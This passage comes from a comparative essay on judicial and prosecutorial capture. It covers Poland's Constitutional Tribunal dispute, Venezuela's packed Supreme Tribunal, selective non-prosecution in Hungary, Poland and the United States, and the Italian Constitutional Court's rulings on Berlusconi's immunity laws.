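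On 26 November a disciplinary panel of three judges suspended Święczkowski for 12 months, partly because he had kept the five from hearing cases. Two of the panel, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski, were among the five. RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego* reports that Święczkowski's lawyers asked for the panel to be replaced, and that Berek, another of the five, rejected the request.

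The case for seating the five judges is much stronger than the case for the way they took control. Besides the Venice Commission, the European Commission urged Nawrocki to accept them, and the European Court of Human Rights told the Polish authorities in an interim measure not to obstruct them, according to Federalna's *Predsjednik Ustavnog suda Poljske suspendovan na 12 mjeseci zbog spora u pravosuđu* (2026). Former presidents of the Tribunal supported the change of leadership, but the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw called its legal basis doubtful, as iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení* (2026) reports. The European Council on Foreign Relations' essay, which denies that there was a coup, concedes that Polish law gives no clear guidance on how to deal with a Tribunal president who obstructs his own court.

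*Whose Coup?* (Scheppele, Pech and Kisilowski, 2026) defends the suspension as a necessary step towards restoring the rule of law. Poland is a better test than Hungary of Scheppele's "asymmetric rupture" with an autocrat's laws, because Tusk lacks the votes to change them. European bodies have given Tusk solid grounds for overriding Nawrocki's refusals, but a European standard that lets judges sit in a case about their own exclusion is much harder to find.

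People waiting for a ruling have the least say in the dispute. Nearly 1,000 cases are pending, according to Deutsche Welle's *Битката за съда*. Korwin-Piotrowska says that Święczkowski decided no citizens' constitutional complaints in 2026, but she is his rival and has an interest in saying so.

Both sides also talk of prosecution. Żurek accuses the old leadership of shielding former officials from prosecutors, and the assembly that Korwin-Piotrowska convened has lifted Święczkowski's immunity at prosecutors' request. Nawrocki's office warned in April that an oath taken before anyone but the president would involve a serious criminal offense. A judge on either side therefore has to consider who will run the prosecution service after the next election, due in autumn 2027.

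The European Council on Foreign Relations' essay proposes replacing the Tribunal with a new court under rules that both camps accept, and smaller parties on both sides like the idea. Polls suggest that no one will win a clear majority in 2027, which might make a compromise easier. But talks on such a plan have stalled, and a commentator in Super Express' *Bogdan Święczkowski zawieszony na rok* (2026) thinks an agreement became unlikely once Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of PiS, objected and demanded a change of government.

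## Venezuela: a packed Supreme Tribunal, 1999 to 2026

Hugo Chávez became president in 1999 and replaced the constitution that year, which Law and Justice could never do in Poland. A constituent assembly dominated by his supporters wrote the new constitution, which abolished the Senate, lengthened the president's term from five years to six and gave him more control over the armed forces. The assembly also dismissed and replaced most of the Supreme Court's judges, as Corrales recounts in *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999-2021* (2023). The country's highest court is now the Supreme Tribunal of Justice. Its Constitutional Chamber can annul laws, and its Electoral Chamber rules on disputed elections.

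In 2004 Chávez's party packed the new court too, although a friendly assembly had chosen its judges. Such judges don't always stay friendly. *Courts between Democracy and Hybrid Authoritarianism* (2011) describes the court's Constitutional Chamber as briefly influential early in Chávez's rule, until the government's intervention in 2004 politicized the court further and reduced its role in making policy.

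A court that might rule either way had also become a bigger risk to Chávez than it was in 1999. In 2002 the military refused to put down mass protests and forced him out for less than 48 hours. The following year civic groups were pressing for a referendum to recall him.

### The law of 2004

In May 2004 a new law increased the Tribunal from 20 seats to 32. Together with existing vacancies, this gave Chávez's party 17 seats to fill, enough that the new judges could outvote all the others combined.

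The law also let a simple majority of the legislature remove a judge, which Corrales says violated the constitution. This may have been as important as the extra seats. Chávez's allies had already seen that judges could stop supporting the people who appointed them, and now they could dismiss any who did. The power to annul the rule belonged to the Tribunal, and most of its members owed their seats to the same law.

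The packed court soon helped the government capture other institutions. The constitution called for civil society and the legislature to nominate the members of the National Electoral Council, which runs elections, but in 2005 the Tribunal appointed them instead. The opposition boycotted that year's legislative election, which left the ruling party with every seat. By 2006, according to Corrales, the prosecutor general, the ombudsman and the central bank had also become subservient to the president. The expected sanction for an ally of Chávez was now low, since he had little to fear at any stage from the decision to charge him to the final appeal.

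### Judges who could lose their posts

Few cases start in the Supreme Tribunal, so the government also needed some influence over the judges below it. Many of them had no tenure, and Corrales found that they were often penalized for ruling "the wrong way". Even before the 2004 law, the body that administered the courts had fired three judges who ruled against the government in controversial cases. A judge without tenure can work out which rulings are dangerous from what happened to colleagues, without instructions from a minister.

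Members of the Tribunal had more status but were not entirely safe either. Bárbara César Siero left in 2024, after a decade as a magistrate, with little explanation. According to El País' *El Supremo de Venezuela se reorganiza con suplentes*, the authorities had detained two of her brothers, military officers whom they accused of conspiracy, before the Tribunal declared her post vacant and brought in a substitute. The newspaper also reports that two magistrates became ambassadors or envoys abroad and that another joined the cabinet as labor minister in 2026. As with Bolsonaro's chief prosecutor, the prospect of a better job could help keep a magistrate loyal.

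### 45,474 rulings

A study that Corrales cited in 2015 found that none of the 45,474 rulings the Tribunal had issued since 2005 went against the government.

Corrales mentions the study only in passing, and the total is less informative than it looks. A supreme court spends much of its time on procedural orders and private disputes in which the government has no stake. The total also depends on how the researchers classified mixed rulings, such as one that annulled part of a decree. People who expect to lose also stop suing, so the cases that reached the court may have been unusual.

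Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the government never losing. If only one ruling in a hundred decided a real dispute with the government, an independent court that ruled against it in just 5 percent of those disputes would still have done so about 23 times. Opponents' reluctance to sue could explain some of the gap, but the court's capture gave them reason to be reluctant.

The count measures the Tribunal's willingness to rule against the state. It does not measure how the Tribunal treated the government's business allies in their private disputes, or how many of them an independent prosecutor would have charged. But when an ally's offense was a deal with the state, ruling against the ally is hard to separate from ruling against the state.

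### How the government used a court it controlled

A captured court makes what Corrales calls the use, abuse and non-use of law easier. An example of use is a 2010 law that barred organizations from receiving foreign money if they defended political rights or monitored public bodies. Their directors could lose the right to run for office for up to eight years. The legislature had passed the law properly, and a court that never ruled against the government was not going to find it unconstitutional.

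Abusing the law requires judges who will accept weak evidence against opponents. In 2014 the authorities arrested Leopoldo López, an opposition leader, on charges of inciting violence during large protests. Corrales says the only evidence was López's writings in favor of a change of government, which had supposedly incited the protesters "subliminally".

The presidential election of April 2013 is an example of non-use, because rules on campaigning and voting remained in force but no institution would apply them to the ruling party. Maduro won by about 235,000 votes, or 1.5 percentage points. The opposition alleged irregularities and asked for the election to be annulled or held again at roughly 5,700 voting tables. The electoral council refused, and the Tribunal dismissed the complaint.

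Business owners faced the same combination. A 2014 price law banned profits above 30 percent and made it an offense to cause "economic destabilization", a phrase that could cover spreading a rumor. With rules this broad, many companies could be in breach of something, and an owner's safety depended on the government choosing not to enforce them. Businessmen who fell from favor found that the government could reverse that choice.

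### The Tribunal against an elected legislature

In 2015 the opposition won a qualified majority in the National Assembly, enough for some decisions that a simple majority cannot take, but it could not change the Tribunal. According to *Venezuela*, a May 2026 statement by the International Commission of Jurists, Chávez's government in 2010 and Maduro's in 2015 had pushed judges into retirement and appointed new ones so that future parliamentary majorities would have no say over who sat on the court. Poland's outgoing majority tried something similar in 2015 with two seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, but that court ruled that it had overstepped its authority.

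According to El País, the Tribunal then argued that the deputies were in contempt because of their confrontations with Maduro, and in 2017 it stripped the Assembly of its constitutional functions. The Tribunal's Constitutional Chamber took over some of those functions, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights condemned its rulings. When the Assembly appointed its own magistrates, the authorities persecuted them.

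The Venezuelan opposition got much less from its majority than Tisza did in Hungary, because the Tribunal had kept wide powers and the government controlled it. An ally of Maduro who worried about the 2015 election would have faced hardly any more legal risk after the government lost the legislature.

The Tribunal also ruled against opposition parties. Infobae's *La ONU pidió a Venezuela garantizar la independencia judicial para evitar sesgos* (2026) reports that several of them lost the right to take part in elections or control of their own leadership through court decisions.

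After the July 2024 presidential election, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner. The opposition alleged fraud and said it had tally sheets showing that he had lost. The Electoral Chamber held a televised ceremony at which people described as technicians authenticated the official tallies. It ignored the opposition's copies and validated the result. The ceremony provided little new evidence, but it let Maduro claim that the country's highest court had examined the election and found it sound.

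### A new president and half a new court

US forces captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, on 3 January 2026. The Tribunal could protect him from Venezuelan voters and deputies but not from a foreign military. That month, its magistrates ordered his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take the oath as acting president, according to *La mayoría de jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan* (2026), an EFE report in Infobae.

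Rodríguez's government then began to replace officials around the courts. Tarek William Saab, the prosecutor general, and the ombudsman both resigned early in the year. JURIST's *UN experts call for transparency in appointment process of Attorney General* (2026) notes that only ruling-party deputies sat on the committee evaluating candidates to succeed them. Larry Devoe became prosecutor general and Eglée González Lobato became ombudsman. According to El País, independence had not been the deciding criterion for either appointment.

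In late April ten magistrates retired or resigned from the Tribunal, and substitutes took their places. One of those who left was a relative of Flores, and another, the former court president Maikel Moreno, was her friend. El País interpreted the departures as a way to end her and Maduro's remaining influence over the courts. Caryslia Rodríguez, who led both the Tribunal and its Electoral Chamber when it validated the 2024 result, stayed on as president, which suggests that the aim was not to punish magistrates for helping Maduro keep power.

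The National Assembly, which the ruling party again controlled, also raised the number of seats from 20 to 32 on 9 May, saying this would speed up proceedings. In 2022 it had cut the number from 32 to 20, supposedly to make the court more efficient. The ICJ asked the authorities to stop changing the size of the court arbitrarily. The new seats and the departures left 24 vacancies, so Delcy Rodríguez's allies were about to choose three quarters of the Tribunal.

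### The agreement to replace everyone

They dropped that selection after talks in August with part of the opposition. The US government was the main force behind the talks, according to Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección*, an Associated Press report. The opposition delegation came from the Assembly elected in 2015. Diario Las Américas' *Revelan listado extraoficial de aspirantes a renovar el Tribunal Supremo de Venezuela* reports that the party of María Corina Machado, the opposition leader and Nobel Peace Prize winner, took no part. On 12 August the two delegations agreed to replace the whole Tribunal.

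A law of 15 September enlarged the committee from 21 members to 23. The committee screens candidates. Deputies kept 11 seats, and people from outside the legislature received 12 instead of 10, which gave them a majority. The committee took office in October. One of the outsiders is the Táchira state coordinator of Foro Penal, a group that monitors political prisoners.

The Rio Times' *Rights Body Urges Fair Venezuela Court Picks* (2026) reports that the Inter-American Commission objected that the committee's 11 deputies, eight of whom have ties to the ruling party, picked its other 12 members. This makes the outsiders' majority less reassuring. The committee's shortlist then goes to the Citizen Power, a branch of the state that includes the prosecutor general and the ombudsman, both of whom took office under Delcy Rodríguez. The Assembly makes the final choice, and the governing alliance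 holds 253 of its 285 seats, or 89 percent. The opposition therefore has no formal way to stop an appointment and depends on the government keeping its promise and on Washington caring whether it does.

The list of 1,066 applicants for the 32 seats did not reassure critics. The applicants include 17 of the 20 sitting magistrates according to Elia (2026), in *La ONU alerta de sesgos al renovar el Supremo de Venezuela*, and at least 16 according to EFE. Caryslia Rodríguez and Tania D'Amelio are among them. D'Amelio read out the ruling that put Delcy Rodríguez in office.

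The committee scores applicants out of 100 on a scale its members approved unanimously. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, welcomed the scale's publication but worried that it favors people who built their careers in the state, especially in the courts and criminal law. In Venezuela, these people are the most likely to have worked for the captured system. *Venezuela* (Velez, 2026), a second statement from the International Commission of Jurists, adds that the scale does not assess a candidate's independence or human rights record.

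Part of the scale is badly designed. It awards 0.8 points for each year of professional experience, up to 12 points at 15 years. But the constitution already requires 15 years, so every lawyer who qualifies through practice gets full marks, and the item cannot separate good candidates from adequate ones. The Venezuelan group Acceso a la Justicia also fears that high scores on other items could make up for too little experience if the committee does not check the minimum first, as Elia explains.

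Dinorah Figuera, who leads the opposition delegation, defends the process and says candidates must pass "more than four filters". The committee has rejected about 200 applications that didn't meet the requirements, according to Montero in *Impugnaciones y exclusiones sacuden el proceso de selección de nuevos magistrados*. Activists and civil groups object to more than 100 applicants.

By early December 2026 the Assembly had not named any of the new magistrates. It had planned to name them on 11 December, but a committee member said the shortlist would not be ready until about the 17th, according to La Verdad's *Comité prevé entregar lista de preseleccionados al TSJ* (2026). Jovem Pan's *Relatora da ONU cobra independência e transparência no Supremo da Venezuela* notes that the Assembly's ordinary session ends on 15 December, so it would have to call an extraordinary one or wait for the session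 that opens on 5 January.

Venezuelan civil groups warn that the renewal could prove cosmetic, according to Global Voices' *Camino a la transición en Venezuela* (2026). The April departures look like a change of patron, because Maduro's friends left and the magistrate who had done most for him in 2024 stayed. The August agreement is more promising, since it put every seat in question and brought in a few people with a record of opposing the government. Still, the ruling alliance can decide the outcome at each stage, and some of its officials and allies may need a friendly court if they lose power.

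The shortlist will be an early test, particularly if it includes Caryslia Rodríguez or D'Amelio. A ruling against Delcy Rodríguez's government on an issue important to it, like the Hungarian Constitutional Court's ruling against Magyar, would be better evidence. Figuera thinks elections are possible in 2027, but the new magistrates will serve a single 12-year term. If the Assembly appoints loyalists now, they could still be deciding cases against today's officials and their business partners in the late 2030s.

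## Prosecutors who spared the government's allies

Chávez's party had to fill 17 seats to secure Venezuela's highest court, but a leader who wants to stop criminal cases against his friends may need only one loyal official. Most prosecution services are hierarchies, and the person at the top can usually take over a case or leave it with someone who will not pursue it.

A prosecution service is the easiest check to capture, and its capture is hard to see. A judge who acquits a minister's friend has to hold a trial and, in many countries, give reasons that a higher court can review. If a prosecutor never charges the friend, there is no judgment to appeal, and the public may learn only that investigators found no crime.

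### How to recognize selective non-prosecution

Proving selective non-prosecution requires comparing how prosecutors treated allies and other people when the evidence was similar. Outsiders can rarely do this because they cannot see the files, and prosecutors also drop many cases for good reasons. An office's overall record is weak evidence, since an office that charges nine suspects in ten can still spare the tenth because he is related to someone powerful.

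The evidence that prosecutors protected an ally is stronger if they declined a detailed file from an independent body, or if investigators skipped an obvious step such as questioning a suspect. Sometimes prosecutors resign and explain why. The most useful evidence is how the same office handled a similar case against the opposition. A successor may reopen the case, but that doesn't prove the earlier prosecutors were protecting anyone, because he may owe his job to the old government's rivals or have evidence they lacked.

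### Péter Polt and the street lights

Péter Polt stood for parliament as a Fidesz candidate in 1994 and first became Hungary's chief prosecutor in 2000, during Orbán's first government. He returned to the post in 2010, after Orbán returned to power. Népszava's *Megválasztották Polt Péter utódját a legfőbb ügyészi poszton* blames him for the fact that hardly any of the corruption scandals of the next 15 years reached a court.

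Parliament elects the chief prosecutor by a two-thirds vote for a nine-year term. An incumbent whose term ran out stayed on until parliament elected a successor, so a party with just over a third of the seats could keep him in place. In May 2025 Polt resigned to join the Constitutional Court. This allowed Fidesz to install a successor for a full term before the 2026 election, and it chose Gábor Bálint Nagy, who had run Polt's private office.

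The best-documented case from Polt's time involves Elios Innovatív, which won 35 contracts between 2011 and 2015, worth about €40 million, to install new street lights in Hungarian towns. István Tiborcz, Orbán's son-in-law, co-owned and helped manage the company for most of that time, and EU funds were meant to pay for much of the work. Világgazdaság's *Újra reflektorfényben az Elios-ügy* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister's Office cleared eight tenders that favored Elios, which had a competitor in only one of them. The office said Orbán had no influence over its checks, and Tiborcz denies ever discussing the contracts with him.

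Police opened an inquiry in 2015 after opposition politicians complained, and closed it a year later without finding a crime. They had examined a secret recording from 2012 but did not consider it evidence of an offense. According to Direkt36, the recording shows Elios helping to prepare a project in the town of Szekszárd nearly two years before the company won the tender. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, accepted as fact that the mayor and an Elios manager had discussed the project months before the government announced the tender.

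OLAF sent Hungary its findings in January 2018. It had found evidence of organized fraud in 17 of the 35 tenders, according to Index's *Elios investigation closed* (2018), and it recommended withdrawing €43.7 million in EU money. But OLAF cannot charge anyone. Hungarian police opened a second inquiry that month and closed it on 6 November, again because they had found no crime.

An opposition member of parliament asked Polt why his own office had not investigated. Polt replied in a letter, described in Népszava's *Polt hivatala is nyomozhatott volna Elios-ügyben*, that under a new procedural code the police run an inquiry until they question a suspect, and only then do prosecutors take charge. The police had never questioned a suspect, so the inquiry never reached that stage. The same code lets prosecutors take over any investigation. Polt did not dispute this, but said it was an exception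 he had no duty to use.

Polt's answer may have been legally correct, and it shows how little a prosecutor has to do to spare someone. The police could stop before naming a suspect, and Polt could cite that as his reason for not intervening.

The Elios case also allows a comparison that is usually missing, between how the government handled reports about its allies and its opponents. According to Atlatszo's *Hungarian authorities secretive about OLAF’s report on fraud committed by Orban’s son-in-law* (2019), Orbán's government published an OLAF report on a Budapest metro line, a case that involved politicians from earlier left-wing governments. When the opposition politician Benedek Jávor asked for the Elios report, which also came from OLAF, both a ministry and Polt's office refused. This comparison shows a difference in publicity, not in charging.

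The government then gave up the EU money for the Elios projects, so Hungarian taxpayers paid instead. Atlatszo's *This is how authorities sabotaged the fraud investigation against Orban’s son-in-law* (2019) says this ended OLAF's right to investigate, and argues that the police deliberately overlooked evidence of crimes in OLAF's letters to the towns. Atlatszo infers intent from what investigators failed to do, and has no order telling them to spare Tiborcz. Still, outsiders are unlikely to find much stronger evidence of this kind than a detailed referral that ended without a single suspect.

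Hungarian law offered some ways to challenge a closed corruption inquiry in court. In 2024 a Budapest district court rejected one such challenge, and its decision could not be appealed (Budai Központi Kerületi Bíróság, 2024). Sereg (2026) reports in *Könnyített a Tisza-kormány, mert nem működik a korrupcióellenes csodafegyver* that Magyar's government has since eased the rules for citizens who take corruption cases to court when prosecutors do nothing, because the procedure wasn't working.

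### The arrests of 2026

Nagy announced his resignation on 22 July 2026, about two months after Magyar took office, and left on 25 August. ČT24 quotes him as saying he wanted to protect the service's independence from political fights. Magyar had repeatedly called him Orbán's puppet.

Parliament rejected the first candidate to succeed him. On 3 November it elected Péter Fejes, a retired deputy chief prosecutor from Vas county, by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz boycotted the vote, and one party again supplied all the votes needed to elect a chief prosecutor. Fejes apologized to parliament for some of the service's decisions and for its inaction, according to Boursorama's *La Hongrie élit un nouveau procureur général après la chute d'Orban* (2026), an AFP report.

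But the service had changed course before he arrived. The day before Nagy announced his resignation, prosecutors raided a center that hosted Fidesz's servers. The most prominent arrests came in September and October, when Hungary had no chief prosecutor. The timing could mean either that honest prosecutors were finally free to act or that officials who had pleased the old government were now pleasing the new one.

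Police detained two former ministers, Balázs Hankó and Miklós Seszták, on 28 September, hours after parliament lifted their immunity. Prosecutors allege that the National Cultural Fund improperly distributed 17.3 billion forints (€47 million) in 1,079 grants between September 2025 and March 2026, and that some of the money paid for election campaigning. Hankó, the culture minister at the time, denies wrongdoing and calls the case political, UNN's *In Hungary, two former ministers in Orbán’s government were detained* reports.

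Seszták was development minister from 2014 to 2018. Investigators allege that he took bribes from construction companies, and that he and the head of the state asset manager received about 11 billion forints between them. He denies it. Daily News Hungary's *Minister aus der Orbán-Ära festgenommen* (2026) says a Budapest court found the suspicion well founded and ordered him detained for 30 days.

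György Matolcsy, Orbán's economy minister and then governor of the central bank from 2013 to 2025, was arrested on 21 October. Under him, the bank gave more than 266 billion forints to a group of foundations. Prosecutors allege that on 28 February 2025, his second-to-last working day, a company managing the foundations' wealth signed a sham loan of securities. Infostart's *Elrendelték Matolcsy György letartóztatását is* (2026) reports their claim that the loan was meant to let Matolcsy and his son Ádám keep directing the money after he left. Matolcsy denies wrongdoing, and his lawyer disputes that the alleged acts amount to fraud. A court has extended his detention to 23 February 2027.

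Seszták was the first person detained on the orders of the National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, which parliament created on 28 July. The office investigates the misuse of public assets and can bring some criminal cases itself. It can also ask a court to annul a contract and reverse its effects, or put a supervisor in a company to approve what it does with its property.

Hungary's National Asset Protection and Recovery Office must investigate any company that, together with its affiliates, drew at least 75 percent of its revenue from public contracts, subsidies and similar sources in any of the previous five years. Mondaq's *Hungarian Parliament Establishes The National Asset Protection And Recovery Office* (2026) also notes that, apart from fines, companies cannot directly challenge the office's investigative work in an administrative court. The 75 percent rule makes it harder to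 spare the government's allies because the office has to open those investigations, though it can still decide what to do with the results.

Civil groups objected that the first draft of the bill on Hungary's Asset Recovery Office provided no judicial control over measures restricting people's rights. Parliament added judicial control and a human rights officer who can investigate complaints but cannot overturn decisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Parliament Adds Safeguards to Asset Recovery Office* (2026).

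Magyar has made the charge of political persecution easier to believe by mocking Orbán while announcing the ministers' detention and by telling thieves to tremble when Fejes was elected. But judges have reviewed the detentions, and in November one moved a lawyer in the Matolcsy case from jail to supervision at home. On the day Parliament lifted the ministers' immunity, it also lifted Magyar's own, in a case about a stolen phone. A fairer test will be whether prosecutors pursue a Tisza politician over public money.

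### Poland: the minister as chief prosecutor

Law and Justice captured Poland's prosecution service faster than any of its courts. Poland had separated the offices of justice minister and prosecutor general in 2010. In March 2016, less than four months after the party formed its government, a law merging them again took effect, and Zbigniew Ziobro held both. He could give prosecutors orders in individual cases, reverse their decisions and move cases between offices, which let a member of the cabinet decide whether to investigate his colleagues.

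Defenders of the merger argued that voters could hold a minister responsible for failures in fighting crime. The American attorney general also sits in the cabinet and heads the federal prosecutors, so the arrangement is not unusual in itself. In 2017 the Venice Commission objected to giving the holder of both offices such wide powers over individual cases. It recommended separating the offices, or at least keeping the minister out of individual cases.

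Before losing power in 2023, PiS moved some of Ziobro's powers to his deputy, the national prosecutor, whom a new minister could not dismiss without the president's written consent. Tusk's first justice minister, Adam Bodnar, got around this in January 2024 by declaring that the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, had never validly returned from retirement and so did not hold the post. Supreme Court judges nominated by the altered judicial council later sided with Barski, but the government did not accept their ruling.

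Tusk's coalition promised to separate the offices again, yet Waldemar Żurek still held both in late 2026. He may use the powers more fairly than Ziobro did, but a future PiS minister would inherit them too.

### The United States: the Adams case

In the United States, a government order to drop the corruption case against Eric Adams, the Democratic mayor of New York, became public within hours. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had charged him in September 2024 with bribery, fraud and soliciting illegal foreign donations. They alleged that he accepted luxury travel and campaign money from Turkish sources and pressed the fire department to let a new Turkish consulate building open without an inspection. Adams pleaded not guilty.

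On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general and a former defense lawyer for Trump, told the Manhattan office to drop the charges. His memo's main reasons were that the timing of the case and the conduct of the former US attorney had created an appearance of impropriety and threatened to interfere with the 2025 mayoral election, and that the case kept Adams from focusing fully on illegal immigration and violent crime. Bove wrote that the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He wanted a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let prosecutors bring the charges again.

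Danielle Sassoon, whom the Trump administration had made acting US attorney in Manhattan, refused to drop the case and resigned. In a letter to the attorney general, she wrote that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered help with immigration enforcement in return for dismissal. Bove and Adams's lawyers denied any such bargain. Bove moved the case to the Public Integrity Section, the Washington unit that the department created after Watergate to handle corruption cases. Its acting chief and several colleagues also resigned before one of the remaining lawyers signed the request to dismiss.

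Judge Dale Ho granted dismissal on 2 April 2025 because a court cannot make the government prosecute someone. But he dismissed the case "with prejudice", which bars prosecutors from bringing the same charges again. He reasoned that Mayor Adams's freedom would otherwise appear to depend on how well he carried out the administration's immigration policy. Ho found no support for the claim of impropriety and wrote that everything about the case "smacks of a bargain". He did not rule on whether Adams was guilty.

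Ho removed the threat of renewed prosecution against Adams, but only by making the mayor's protection permanent. A later prosecutor could undo the two closures that protected Tiborcz, but new prosecutors under a future administration cannot reverse the court order protecting Adams.

### What later prosecutors can still recover

On 3 December 2026, prosecutors annulled the 2018 decision to close the Elios inquiry and ordered it to continue. They said earlier investigators had not sufficiently established the facts, according to 444's *Újraindult a nyomozás a Tiborcz Istvánhoz kötődő Elios-ügyben* (2026). They also want to examine why the government withdrew the projects from its EU accounts. Tiborcz's office offered to cooperate and pointed out that two inquiries had found no crime. It also defended the quality of the lamps, though Portfolio's *Megszólalt Tiborcz István a vádhatóság most indított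 eljárása után* (2026) notes that this is a separate question from how Elios won the contracts.

Prosecutors also reopened an inquiry that day into an EU-funded employment program for Roma. The organization running it had spent money on cars, unusable offices and a villa, and the promised network of job offices never opened. The tax authority had closed the inquiry in 2022, after seven years. Prosecutors cited new evidence for reopening it, so the decision is weaker evidence about their predecessors' conduct than the Elios decision.

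Documents survive a delayed prosecution best. OLAF's report and the contracts still exist, but witnesses must now remember meetings from as long ago as 2012. Suspects can also use the time to move money or flee. In the Matolcsy case, the court noted that the suspects might have unknown assets abroad and that two other people involved were already outside the country. 444's *Elrendelte a bíróság Matolcsy György letartóztatását* (2026) adds that the court thought the suspects had until then been able to trust that nobody would hold them responsible. They may therefore have left some evidence in place, since people who expect no prosecution have less reason to destroy it.

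The limitation period is harder to overcome. In Hungary it generally equals the longest prison sentence for the offense, with a minimum of five years. The Elios contracts date from 2011 to 2015, so a court may have to decide whether the earlier inquiries restarted the period. The asset recovery office's civil claims do not require a conviction, so the state could recover money even if nobody goes to prison.

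Article 44 of Poland's constitution suspends the limitation period for offenses committed by public officials, or on their orders, for as long as political reasons prevent prosecution. A later prosecutor still has to show that the reasons were political, and the rule may not cover a businessman who acted without an official's orders.

Prosecutors in the United States must charge most federal crimes within five years. If an administration spares an ally for one four-year term, its successor has about a year to charge him for an offense from the first weeks of that term and nearly five years for one from the last weeks. If he is spared for two terms, the successor can no longer charge him for offenses from roughly the first three years.

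## Italy: Berlusconi's immunity laws and the Constitutional Court

Silvio Berlusconi could not put an ally in charge of prosecutions, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary with Péter Polt. Italian prosecutors are career magistrates whose appointments and promotions depend on a judicial council, not a minister, and the constitution obliges them to prosecute crimes. When Berlusconi became prime minister for the second time in 2001, he owned Italy's largest private television company and was already on trial in Milan. His coalition had a majority in both houses of Parliament, so it could change the law that prosecutors applied.

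Between 2002 and 2010, Italy's parliament passed several laws that critics called ad personam, meaning worded generally but written to help one person. Three would have halted Berlusconi's trials, but the Constitutional Court annulled two and weakened the third. Two less prominent laws protected him better by narrowing the offense of false accounting and shortening limitation periods.

### A court that no majority could fill

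The Constitutional Court has 15 judges. Parliament elects five, the president of the republic appoints five and the country's highest courts choose five. Each judge serves a single nine-year term, while a parliament lasts five years at most. Parliament can elect a judge only with the votes of at least three fifths of its members, so the governing coalition and the opposition usually shared the five seats. Even a coalition that filled all five would have been three judges short of a majority.

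Fidesz escaped such limits by changing the constitution. In Italy, each house must approve an amendment twice, at least three months apart, and an absolute majority is enough in the second vote. Hardt and Eliantonio (2011), in *‘Thou Shalt be Saved’ (from Trial)?*, a comparison of European immunity rules, explain that opponents can then demand a referendum unless two thirds of each house approved the amendment. Berlusconi's coalition had the votes to pass an amendment but could not count on winning a referendum. In 2006 voters rejected its plan to rewrite much of the constitution, which would also have let Parliament fill seven of the Court's seats instead of five.

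### The 2003 law: five officeholders

In June 2003 Parliament suspended the criminal trials of the president of the republic, the prime minister, and the presidents of the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies and the Constitutional Court for as long as they held office. The suspension covered any offense unconnected with their official duties, including offenses from before they took office. The limitation period stopped running during the suspension.

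Berlusconi was then on trial for allegedly bribing judges, and within days the Milan court asked the Constitutional Court to review the law. The defense argued that the question was of no general interest because the law applied to no other pending trial. That argument supported the criticism that the law was ad personam, made for one person. The Court answered that nobody had proved there were no other such trials, and that the law would cover future trials in any case.

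In *Sentenza 24/2004* (2004), the Italian Constitutional Court accepted that the undisturbed work of the highest offices is worth protecting and that Parliament may suspend trials for reasons outside the trial itself. But it noted that the suspension under review applied to every ordinary offense, however serious, and that no judge could consider the circumstances of a case. The suspension also had no fixed end, because an officeholder could prolong it by winning another term or moving to another of the five posts.

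The Court therefore found that the law violated Article 3 of the constitution, which guarantees equality before the law. It added that the law treated the prime minister differently from his own ministers without good reason, while treating five very different offices alike. It found that the law also violated Article 24, which protects the right to go to court and to defend oneself. An officeholder who wanted to clear his name had to resign first, and anyone seeking damages from him had to wait. The judges rejected the defenders' argument that nobody lost any right permanently, because a trial that stops indefinitely already harms both sides.

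Those two violations were enough to annul the law, so the Court did not rule on the other objections, including the argument that Parliament should have amended the constitution. The bribery trial resumed, and Berlusconi was acquitted in 2007.

### The 2008 law: a second attempt

Berlusconi lost the 2006 election but returned to power in 2008, and that July his coalition passed a new suspension, known as the *lodo Alfano* after the justice minister, Angelino Alfano. It no longer covered the president of the Constitutional Court, and it corrected several faults the Court had found in 2004. An officeholder could waive the suspension and generally could not use it again in a later post. Judges could still hear urgent evidence, and people seeking damages could move their claims to a civil court, which had to give those claims priority.

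The Court annulled this law too, in October 2009. It reportedly split nine to six, according to the commentary *La Corte costituzionale sul c.d. “lodo Alfano”*.

The Italian Constitutional Court reasoned in *Judgment No. 262 of 2009* that the constitution itself sets out the immunities of ministers, members of parliament and the president. These immunities are exceptions to equality before the law, and together they affect the balance between the branches of the state. An ordinary law may supply procedures for applying them but may not add to them.

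Berlusconi's lawyers answered that the 2008 law protected the right to a defense, because a prime minister has too little time to prepare for hearings, and that it created no privilege of office. The Court pointed out that the law did nothing for the many other defendants with demanding work, and that any defendant who was unable to attend could already ask for a postponement. The official report on the bill had also given its purpose as "continuity and regularity in the exercise of the highest public functions". The Court therefore concluded that the suspension was a privilege of office, which Parliament could create only by amending the constitution.

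The Court found a violation of Article 3 combined with Article 138, the rule on amendments. It also repeated that the prime minister is only the first among equals in his cabinet, so giving him an immunity that his ministers lacked was unjustified. The summary printed above the English translation is therefore misleading in treating the decision as purely procedural.

Alfano complained that the Court should have raised this point in 2004, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Lodo Alfano bocciato* reported. He had some reason to be annoyed, since his government had fixed faults the Court had listed, and the Court then rejected the law for one it hadn't. But the Milan judges had already argued in 2003 that such a law needed a constitutional amendment, and the Court had expressly left their other objections open. The government took a risk by passing an ordinary law because it was quicker than amending the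 constitution.

Berlusconi was friendly with at least some of the judges. Blitz Quotidiano's *Lodo Alfano bocciato la sentenza dopo sei mesi di polemiche* reports that the press learned, months before the ruling, that Judge Luigi Mazzella had hosted a dinner for Berlusconi, Alfano and another constitutional judge, Paolo Maria Napolitano. Mazzella had served as a minister under Berlusconi. Both judges took part in the case, and the Court does not publish individual votes. Two friendly judges were too few to save the law in a court whose members came from three different sources.

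### The 2010 law: "legitimate impediment"

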